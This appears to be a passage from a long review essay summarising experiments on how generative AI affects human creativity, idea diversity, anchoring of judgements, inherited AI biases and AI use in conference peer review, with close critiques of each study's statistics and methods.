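In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story suitable for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Of the people who could ask for ideas, 88% did so at least once.

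Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories people wrote alone. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The writers who had scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story from 0 to 100 on how similar its embedding was to the average of the others in its group. The score was about 90 in the control group, 0.87 points higher with access to one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher with access to five. These increases were about a tenth of the control group's 8.1-point range. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

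The AI influenced individual stories more than it made them alike. Stories were about four points closer to the AI idea their writer had received than the control group's stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. But they were less than one point closer to each other than the control stories were, probably because GPT-4 had given different writers different ideas. The essays written with GPT-3 in Padmakumar and He's study also showed more AI influence than similarity to each other.

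The size of the group effect is less certain than the published *p* values suggest. Jo and Raghavan (2026) explain in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* that each person's similarity score depends on everyone else's text, so ordinary statistical tests treat the scores as more independent than they are. The effect may also depend on how the AI produces its ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified rerun with 97 stories, in which ideas from an AI with varied personas did not make the stories more similar.

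*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short prompts for getting past a creative block. The 36 participants brainstormed with both tools. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but the ideas of different people were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards.

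Someone checking their own list for variety would therefore miss the problem. The employee might ask a chatbot for ten arguments about working from home and get ten that have little in common, but a colleague who asks the same question could get eight of the same ten.

### An experiment with the opposite result

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) showed example ideas to more than 800 people from over 40 countries, then asked them to think of their own. Some people saw only examples by earlier participants, while others saw a few or many by ChatGPT. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more diverse and made that diversity grow faster, but it did not make individual ideas more creative. Seeing a few AI examples had no such effect, and labelling the examples as AI made no overall difference.

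The results may differ from Doshi and Hauser's partly because the comparison groups differed. Doshi and Hauser's control group wrote without seeing anyone else's ideas. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people who saw no AI examples still saw human ones, which could have led them to repeat each other. ChatGPT's examples might then have added ideas that weren't already circulating. If so, AI narrows the range of ideas when people would otherwise think alone, but can widen it when they would otherwise copy each other. This is a guess, because the two experiments also used different tasks.

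The wider literature more often finds that AI narrows the range of people's ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect. It was stronger in tasks that limit what an answer can be about. Such tasks have fewer possible answers, so a few popular AI suggestions can cover more of what people might have said.

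### What remains after people write or edit for themselves

If people paste AI text into their work, they may end up with similar ideas just because they pasted similar text. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, largely avoided this problem by having the AI comment on people's essays instead of writing them. Their 247 participants had five minutes for each of two short essays. In one group, a chatbot read the essay as participants wrote it and gave feedback in messages of at most 50 words.

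A language model then extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers averaged the similarity between points. The average was 0.735 for people who wrote without AI and 0.748 for those who used one chatbot (*p* = 0.033). Advice alone may be enough to bring people's ideas closer. But the difference is tiny, and the *p* value isn't far below the usual threshold. People could also ask the chatbot for arguments, so some of its phrases may have ended up in their essays.

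Jo and Raghavan studied people who could use AI much more freely. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Of those with the chatbot, 91% in the story task and 83% in the pitch task asked it for at least one complete draft. Many of the drafted stories had similar openings, such as "I woke up in...".

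People edited the AI's drafts heavily. The first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the final texts, as measured by embeddings. In the story task, editing removed almost all the extra similarity in wording, but the embeddings of AI-assisted stories were still more alike than those of stories people wrote alone. This is probably the closest existing test of whether similarity survives rewriting, and it suggests that editing removes shared wording before it removes deeper similarities.

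Some of those deeper similarities may not be in the ideas. At least two of the seven embedding models were designed to capture style, and edited AI drafts tend to keep a common style. The writers also had up to five minutes to plan their stories before they could use the chatbot, so many may have already chosen a plot by then. In the camera task, the descriptions also still shared wording. Everyone had to describe the same features in no more than 125 words, which left little room to vary.

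Jo and Raghavan promised half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among participants with AI, the originality group wrote more varied pitches than the quality group on six of the seven embedding measures, but the difference wasn't significant for stories. The originality group's pitches were still less varied than those of people without AI. People in this group still used the chatbot but kept less of its text, so their own editing probably accounts for much of the added variety.

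In the story task, stories by people who kept the least AI text were about as varied as the control group's, even though these people were more likely than others to request full drafts. Reading an AI draft may therefore do little to make people's stories alike if they then write their own. But people chose how much text to keep, so those who kept little may already have had more unusual stories in mind.

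### When the AI does the rewriting

In all of these experiments, the person worked on the text last. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that researchers have seldom varied when the human contributes. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse order in student essays, where a person writes first and the AI rewrites.

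Inoshita and colleagues took 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite each one three times, using a different prompt each time. In one prompt, they only asked it to improve the essay. In another, they asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments with rebuttals, and improve the logical connections, while keeping the student's main arguments. In the last, they told it to rewrite the essay "in your own way". With the originals and 1,375 essays written entirely by AI, they had 6,875 texts.

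GPT-5 then scored every text from 1 to 5 on five structural features. The table shows how much the variance of the scores changed from the students' originals. A minus sign means the rewritten essays differed less from one another.

| Feature | "Improve this essay" | Specific instructions | "In your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections between and within paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
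| Departure from standard templates | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% (n.s.) | +46% |
| Movement between abstract claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The choice of prompt had the most effect on how much the essays varied in depth of argument. Specific instructions increased that variation, while the two vaguer prompts roughly halved it. The choice hardly mattered for logical connections. After the AI revised the essays, the third with the weakest connections rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, and the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

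Despite its title, the study can't show whether students think alike, because no student used AI and the scores measure an essay's structure, not its ideas. Two essays can both score 4 for logical connections while arguing opposite cases. The AI could also have added the same counterargument to hundreds of essays, and their depth scores might still have become more varied. The study does show that asking AI to improve an essay generally can erase differences in how well people organise an argument. A teacher might use those differences to judge how well each student reasons.

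### Do the models themselves give the same answers?

AI is most likely to make people's ideas converge if it gives many of them similar suggestions. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that it does, even across models from different companies, and called this an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

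Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor and 13.6% to a weaver (some answers used more than one metaphor). Of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared with them, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were still heavily concentrated on one idea. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it is a poor guide to the others.

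Schaeffer and colleagues' other main objection is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence because answers to unrelated prompts typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. So some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison implied.

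Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and might choose that metaphor as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most submissions came from AI. Inoshita and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

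The re-examination is less of a problem for the experiments on people, because their control groups answered the same questions. A shared topic raises the similarity scores of both groups, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But the re-examination does show that raw scores mean little on their own, so the average of 0.735 for Kumar and colleagues' control group doesn't show that those people mostly had the same ideas.

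People's ideas can converge even if they use different chatbots. In *IDEAFix* (2026), better prompts made individual AI ideas more novel, but ideas from different models stayed similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt reduced the share of classifiable answers that gave the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

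Models' preferences for certain metaphors may come from the text they first learn from. For *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a model to answer requests for metaphors, using no examples about time. The model then compared time to a river more often than to anything else. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt that comparison.

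### Grant proposals

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from US research funding. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed the proposals that two large universities submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2021 to 2025, as well as the public summaries of all projects the two agencies had funded.

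The researchers estimated AI use from the words in each summary. They measured how far each summary's embedding was from those of the projects the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the summaries from least to most distinctive. Summaries with more AI use tended to be less distinctive in all four datasets. Among funded projects, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a fall in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH.

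This pattern probably involves a change in what researchers propose to do, not just more conventional language. When Qian and colleagues had an AI rewrite summaries from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the rewritten versions were on average almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. Qian and colleagues also compared each researcher's proposals with others by the same person, which rules out the explanation that less original researchers use more AI.

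The result could have other explanations. Researchers might use AI more for routine proposals than for ones they care about, and the routine proposals would have been less distinctive anyway. Qian and colleagues therefore call the result a correlation. They also estimate AI use from wording, so they would miss scientists who took a project idea from a chatbot but wrote the proposal themselves.

At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, though there was no clear relation at the NSF. If proposals that resemble recently funded ones do better, each applicant may gain from using AI while the agency chooses from a narrower set of projects.

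### After the AI is gone

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) warns of a feedback loop in which people absorb common patterns from AI and reproduce them in their own writing. That could happen only if people's writing stayed similar after they stopped using AI.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported this in *When ChatGPT is gone*. For seven days, 61 university students listed unusual uses for everyday objects and proposed new features for products. On days two to six, 31 of them used ChatGPT. No one used it on days one and seven, or about a month later, when they all listed uses for a sponge.

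Students with ChatGPT had more novel and useful ideas while they were using it, but on the seventh day most of that advantage had gone. Liu and colleagues report the same for the final test, but their tables conflict. One table shows almost equal novelty scores of 2.40 and 2.56, while another shows a significant difference of 3.69 points in favour of the students who had used ChatGPT.

The evidence on similarity is inconsistent too. Liu and colleagues measured how similar students' answers were on average and how widely they were spread on a two-dimensional map. If the ideas had become more alike, similarity should be higher and the spread smaller. The table gives both measures for the task of listing uses.

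| Day | Similarity, control | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Spread, control | Spread, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nobody used AI | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 6, one group used ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 7, nobody used AI | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 30, nobody used AI | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

On the seventh day, the ChatGPT group's answers were slightly more similar but no less spread out on the map. A month later, both measures suggested that the answers were still more alike. In the product task, the ChatGPT group's answers were more spread out every day, even when the similarity scores showed that ChatGPT was making them more alike. The map may therefore be a poor measure, in which case it can't support the similarity result either.

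Liu and colleagues report *p* ≤ 0.001 for the difference in similarity after a month, but this probably overstates the certainty. A group of 31 people contains 465 pairs, but each person appears in 30 of them, so one student with unusual answers can change many of the scores. The paper describes ordinary *t*-tests and no correction for this overlap. The final test also had only one task, and some students may have kept using ChatGPT during the month before it.

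No one seems to have replicated the 30-day result, and de Rooij and Biskjaer called the evidence for lasting sameness preliminary in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. If the effect is real, the students may have learned a way of searching for ideas, such as running through the same few categories of use for any object. They probably weren't just remembering ChatGPT's answers, because the sponge was a new object.

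## Do people anchor on AI suggestions when they judge rather than write?

People who see an AI's suggestion while judging something tend to shift their judgment towards the suggestion. Some of this shift is sensible, because the AI may be right. But in several experiments, people kept making a biased system's errors after they stopped using it. The clearest evidence of these lasting errors comes from simple visual tasks with simulated AI systems, and follow-up studies with language models have had mixed results.

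### When moving towards a suggestion is reasonable

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Anchoring can therefore occur even when the first value is uninformative. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) looks for the same effect in AI systems that grade text.

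An AI suggestion usually carries some information. Suppose the employee from the earlier examples has to score another department's plan for home working out of ten. They would give it a 6, the AI gives it a 4, and they settle on 5. Whether this is a bias depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to score too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI's score the weight

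*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²),

where *s* is the typical size of the employee's errors and *a* is the typical size of the AI's. If the two are equally accurate, *w* is one half and 5 is the best answer. If the AI's errors are typically twice as large, *w* is one fifth and the employee should have moved only to 5.6. A number from a wheel of fortune deserves no weight at all. Anchoring on an AI suggestion, in the sense of a bias, is movement beyond what the AI's accuracy justifies.

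Researchers can look for such a bias when they know the right answers. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis, though some may still have given up a correct answer for a wrong one. A stricter method compares each change of mind with the change an ideal reasoner would make, given the accuracy of the advice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) applied this method to language models, which changed their confidence about two and a half times as much as they should have when advice contradicted them. Researchers can also build a known error into an AI's advice and see whether people follow it.

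None of these methods works well when reasonable people disagree about the right answer, because researchers can measure how much an AI suggestion changes people's judgments but not how much it should have changed them.

### Labels that moved towards the model's

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston, which produced more than 7,000 annotations. The New York quotes were about health and vaccines. Annotators could give each of these quotes one or more of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", or none. Five people labelled each quote.

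Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels chosen by GPT-4, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. The table compares the results for the New York quotes.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four chose | 24% | 56–65% |
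| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions did not save time, although annotators who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. These annotators felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on test questions with widely agreed answers. Telling people that the tags came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

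It is unclear how much of this movement was a mistake. Annotators with 20 labels to consider can overlook one, and a suggestion might help them notice it. Annotators without help applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 quotes, while those given a list of GPT-4's tags applied it to 19. The first group may have missed good examples, or the second may have accepted doubtful ones. The unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, so their labels are an imperfect standard. The annotators also had no special knowledge of the communities, and experts might have rejected more of the suggestions.

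### Grading a model against labels it influenced

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with human ones. Schroeder and colleagues did this with the F1 score, which for a single label is

F1 = 2*B* / (*M* + *H*),

where *M* is the number of texts to which the model gives the label, *H* is the number to which people give it, and *B* is the number to which both do. The score is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they never choose the label for the same text.

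In an invented example, a model labels 20 quotes "mistrust". A group of people working without the model also labels 20, but only 8 are the same, so the score is (2 × 8)/(20 + 20), or 0.40. A second group labels the quotes with the model's suggestions on screen. They agree on those 8 quotes and accept 8 of the 12 that only the model had labeled. They also leave out 6 of the 12 that only the first group had labeled, because the model did not suggest the label there. The second group has now labeled 22 quotes and shares 16 with the model, so the score is (2 × 16)/(22 + 20), or 0.76.

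The model's labels are the same in both cases, and only the answer key has changed. If people had accepted every suggestion and added nothing, the model would have scored a perfect 1 however bad its labels were. The test is circular because it uses people's agreement with the model as evidence that the model is right, even though the model's suggestions helped produce that agreement.

In the experiment, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against labels influenced by its own suggestions. An organisation that built its answer key with GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably rank GPT-4 well above Llama, even though the two scored about the same against the unaided labels.

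The score may have risen partly because the suggestions corrected real oversights, but it would also have risen if the annotators had accepted the model's errors. A fairer test would grade the model against labels from people who had never seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would recommend grading a model against labels its own suggestions had influenced. They expect it to happen anyway as more teams have people approve an AI's labels and then treat the result as human judgement.

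Researchers usually take agreement among annotators as a sign that labels are reliable. Here, all five annotators had seen the same suggestions, so their agreement may partly reflect those suggestions. This also matters for anyone who relies on several overseers to catch an AI's errors.

### Evaluating job candidates with suggested phrases

Many judgements begin with a written evaluation, so an AI could influence the judgement by influencing the text. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) tested this with 672 people. Participants read the résumés of "Jennifer" and "John", two equally qualified applicants for a financial analyst job. They then wrote about 150 words on each from memory, using an assistant based on GPT-4o that offered short phrases when they pressed the tab key. They had to look at suggestions at least eight times but didn't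 have to accept any.

The phrases for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group saw phrases about competence, such as "confident in financial analysis", another saw phrases about warmth, such as "social, friendly and approachable", and a third saw neutral ones. The assistant with competence phrases was meant to reduce the stereotype that women are warm but less competent, unlike the biased assistants in most co-writing experiments.

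The suggested phrases changed the evaluations. Participants accepted 73% of the phrases suggested for Jennifer, and the accepted phrases made up 39% of the words written about her. Competence phrases raised the share of words about competence by three percentage points compared with neutral phrases.

The effects on judgement were weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants with competence phrases rated Jennifer's technical skill 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with neutral phrases (*p* = 0.093), and their ratings of her leadership, experience and confidence did not reliably differ. They chose her to lead a difficult project more often than people with warmth phrases did (98 against 75), but not reliably more often than people with neutral phrases. The clearer effect was that they rated her 0.39 points less warm (*p* = 0.002). The table shows their other decisions.

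| | Competence phrases | Neutral phrases | Warmth phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would hire Jennifer | 44.6% | 41.5% | 39.7% |
| Would rather work with Jennifer | 126 people | 149 people | 158 people |
| Average salary for Jennifer | $64,446 | $64,132 | $64,174 |
| Average salary for John | $64,802 | $65,116 | $64,845 |
| Gap in John's favour | $356 | $984 | $671 |

The differences in hiring could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.488). Liu, Lee and Bai conclude that competence phrases eliminated the salary gap, because the gap was statistically significant in the other two groups but not in this one. This does not show that the groups differ from each other. The gap was $628 smaller with competence phrases than with neutral ones, and the reported test results imply a standard error of about $450. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. Half of the reduction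 came from lower offers to John. The gap was also smaller with warmth phrases, which should have widened it if the stereotype explained the salaries.

The ratings may also be a weaker measure of people's impressions of Jennifer than they seem, because participants could see their own evaluations as notes while rating her, and some may have based their answers on those notes. One person explained hiring Jennifer by referring to the ratings they had just given her. A suggested phrase that someone accepted could therefore influence their decision through their notes and then their ratings, without them ever going back to the résumé. However, people who accepted more suggestions did not consistently judge her differently.

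Moving the candidates' salaries closer together counts as an improvement here because the two résumés were equally strong. But the researchers had given the assistant a list of flattering and unflattering traits and a version of Jennifer's résumé with an altered supervisor's letter, so the competence phrases weren't simply reminders of what her résumé contained. Participants writing from memory couldn't check the assistant's suggestions. An assistant with the opposite slant could influence them for the same reason, and the warmth phrases did lower ratings of Jennifer's technical skill by 0.28 points (*p* = 0.031).

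People can adopt a suggested stereotype without writing anything. In Allan, Azcona and colleagues' *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), 782 people across four experiments chose character traits for strangers from photographs of their faces. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the pattern, but less effectively. A face is poor evidence of character, so participants had little reason of their own to reject a recommendation.

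Advice does not always change what people decide. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared people who discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. Participants found the chatbot more rational and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. The much larger *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, found that talking to an AI made people's choices more alike on average, even though the AI tended to favour what each person was already inclined to do.

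### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

An overseer who learns the AI's way of judging, rather than just following one bad suggestion, could repeat the mistake on cases the AI never saw. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested for this with an imaginary disease. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each sample was positive or negative. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light.

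Some participants saw a recommendation from a supposed AI above each image. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which were all 40% dark and 60% light. In the first experiment, people with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for people working alone.

The AI's accuracy did not justify following it. People working alone correctly classified at least 93% of each kind of sample, while the AI was right on 83% overall. When the two disagreed, the person was usually the better judge, though participants may not have realised this.

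In the second experiment, 199 people did the same task and then classified 25 more samples without AI. People who had used the AI misclassified the kind of sample it had always got wrong 18% of the time, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. Five of the new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer. Former AI users classified an average of 2.9 of these five in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for the others.

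Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. Answers on the evenly split samples favour the second explanation, because careless people would have no reason to lean in the AI's direction on images it had never classified.

### Working alone first did not help

Vicente and Matute expected that people who had first practised alone would be harder to mislead. In a third experiment, all 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

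| Order | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

Practicing without the AI first did not protect people from its mistakes. People who had classified these samples almost perfectly on their own made errors five times as often once they saw recommendations, and ended up doing no better than people who had started with the AI. Those who started with the AI barely improved once they worked without it. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations, so many followed the AI despite knowing it was fallible.

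In the experiment, experience with 40 samples was not enough to prevent anchoring on the AI's recommendations. The experiment did not test whether it helps to record a verdict on each case before seeing the AI's answer. Participants in the second half saw the recommendation and the sample together, so they had no earlier verdict of their own to compare with it.

A second series of experiments by the same researchers reproduced the main effect. In the last experiment, reported in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 243 people classified samples, first with or without a biased AI and then all without one. In the second part, the error rate on the critical samples was 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning, 15% for people who had first been warned that AI can be wrong, and 6% for people who had never used it. The difference between the warned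 and unwarned groups was not statistically significant, although the previous experiment had found a clearer benefit from the warning.

In all of these experiments, the unaided samples came directly after the aided ones in a single short session. The results show that errors can persist for minutes after the AI's help ends, but not whether they last for days. The AI was a fixed set of labels, without explanations or conversation.

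### First answers that drift

In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the AI answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. It had learned this bias from 50 earlier participants, who answered "more sad" only 53% of the time.

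When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also shifted, even though they gave these before seeing the AI's answer for that particular group. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI, 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% by the last of six blocks. They can't have been copying, so they must have learned to see, or at least report, more sadness.

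People who worked with human partners showed no such drift, partly because the human answers were less biased and partly because participants believed the answers came from people. When participants saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person, their bias grew less, reaching 55.3%.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, again giving their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by 2 points from their starting level. An algorithm that was always right reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. An algorithm that made large but random errors did not significantly bias them.

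People seem to have adjusted their own judgement towards both the accurate and the biased AI, which helped them only when the AI was right. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI can be rational for someone who believes it is the better judge. But people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally large.

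This also means that an overseer who records a verdict before seeing the AI's, and so hasn't copied it, may still lean toward the AI's judgments after a hundred earlier cases with the same AI. But the two-point shift was small next to the algorithm's 25-point error, and it came from only 30 trials. A follow-up with 50 people who used only the biased algorithm for five blocks found a 5-point bias that was still growing.

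Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a real AI product. They showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the pictures were of white men. Afterwards, people were more likely than before to pick a white man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager. People who had seen abstract patterns instead did not change how often they picked a white man.

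### Follow-ups with language models

Newer studies have tested whether conversations with a language model have lasting effects of this kind. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports the strongest positive result. Its 53 participants rated how wrong various acts were, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with a neutral one. Ratings moved in the first chatbot's direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations and did not change after the neutral conversations. The effect was larger two weeks later.

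That experiment shows that deliberate persuasion can last, but it compares people's views of the same acts they had discussed, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants carried an error over to new cases. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) come closer to testing whether influence from ordinary chatbots carries over in this way. They asked 200 people to advise strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city against a partner's wishes. Participants either discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, or read a fixed AI text about it.

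After the conversation, people gave 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight to personal values such as achievement, relative to social ones, than those who had read the text. Their written advice also kept some of the words and ideas from their own conversation. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference in values had shrunk almost to zero.

The two kinds of experiment differ in ways that could explain why one influence persisted and the other faded. Vicente and Matute's participants saw the AI make the same error ten times, while Rahman and colleagues' participants had a single conversation of up to ten minutes with an AI that took no side. People may also find it easier to pick up a rule about coloured cells than a new set of priorities. To check these explanations, researchers would need a language model to make the same mistake across many written cases,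 such as always marking down home-working plans that neglect trainees, and then test people on new cases weeks later.

Data from everyday use will be hard to interpret, because people can share errors with language models they have never used. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across different kinds of question. The errors were closely correlated before ChatGPT's release (*r* = 0.87) but not afterwards (*r* = −0.28). The models had probably learned the earlier errors from human writing. The later drop doesn't prove that forecasters resisted AI influence, because the questions may also have changed.

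## What happens where professionals already draft judgements with AI help?

Doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients often send much of the AI's advice and leave some of its errors uncorrected. A large randomised trial in peer review found that AI help had almost no effect on paper scores, and another in the courts found almost no effect on how often people appealed, but neither trial could isolate AI's effect on a professional's verdict. Much of the other evidence compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and the two groups may have judged differently even without AI.

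### AI-written reviews at a conference

At large machine-learning conferences, several researchers review each submitted paper, giving it a score and a written explanation. Pangram classed 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the AI-generated and fully human reviews of about 9,000 papers that had one of each.

The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points on a scale that goes up to 10, although the paper's abstract describes it as "a full point higher". Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance, while AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

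Each pair of reviews covered the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the gap. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and lenient reviewers may have chosen it more often. Suppose lenient reviewers score every paper 0.6 points higher than strict ones. If they write 75% of the AI-generated reviews and 25% of the human ones, the AI-generated reviews will average 0.3 points higher even if AI has no effect on anyone's score.

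Such a pattern might arise because reviewers with little time give papers safe, middling scores and leave the writing to a chatbot, while those who have found a serious error have more reason to explain it themselves. Some reviewers may also have decided on a score and a list of criticisms before asking an AI to write them up, in which case the score was their own.

Selection explains the difference in criteria less convincingly. Busy or lenient reviewers have no obvious reason to mention reproducibility more than twice as often as others, so the AI probably supplied many of those comments. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviewers scored the same papers about 0.14 points higher, but those reviewers had also chosen to use AI.

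### A trial of two rules

ICML, another machine-learning conference, avoided the selection problem in 2026 by randomising its rules on AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One policy banned AI at every stage of reviewing. The other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest points or draft the review.

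The trial took 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy and moved a random 10% to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers also compared reviews of the same 940 papers by people randomly assigned to each policy, and found an average difference of only 0.002 points. In the first comparison, reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them slightly better, although differences in length accounted for about half of that advantage.

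These results don't show that AI has no effect on scores, because many reviewers used it under both policies. In a sample, Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the ban and 37% for the others. The policy therefore changed only about 22 reviews in every 100. If it affected scores only through those reviews, the effect of AI text on a score is roughly

(effect of the policy on scores) / (change in the share of reviews with AI text).

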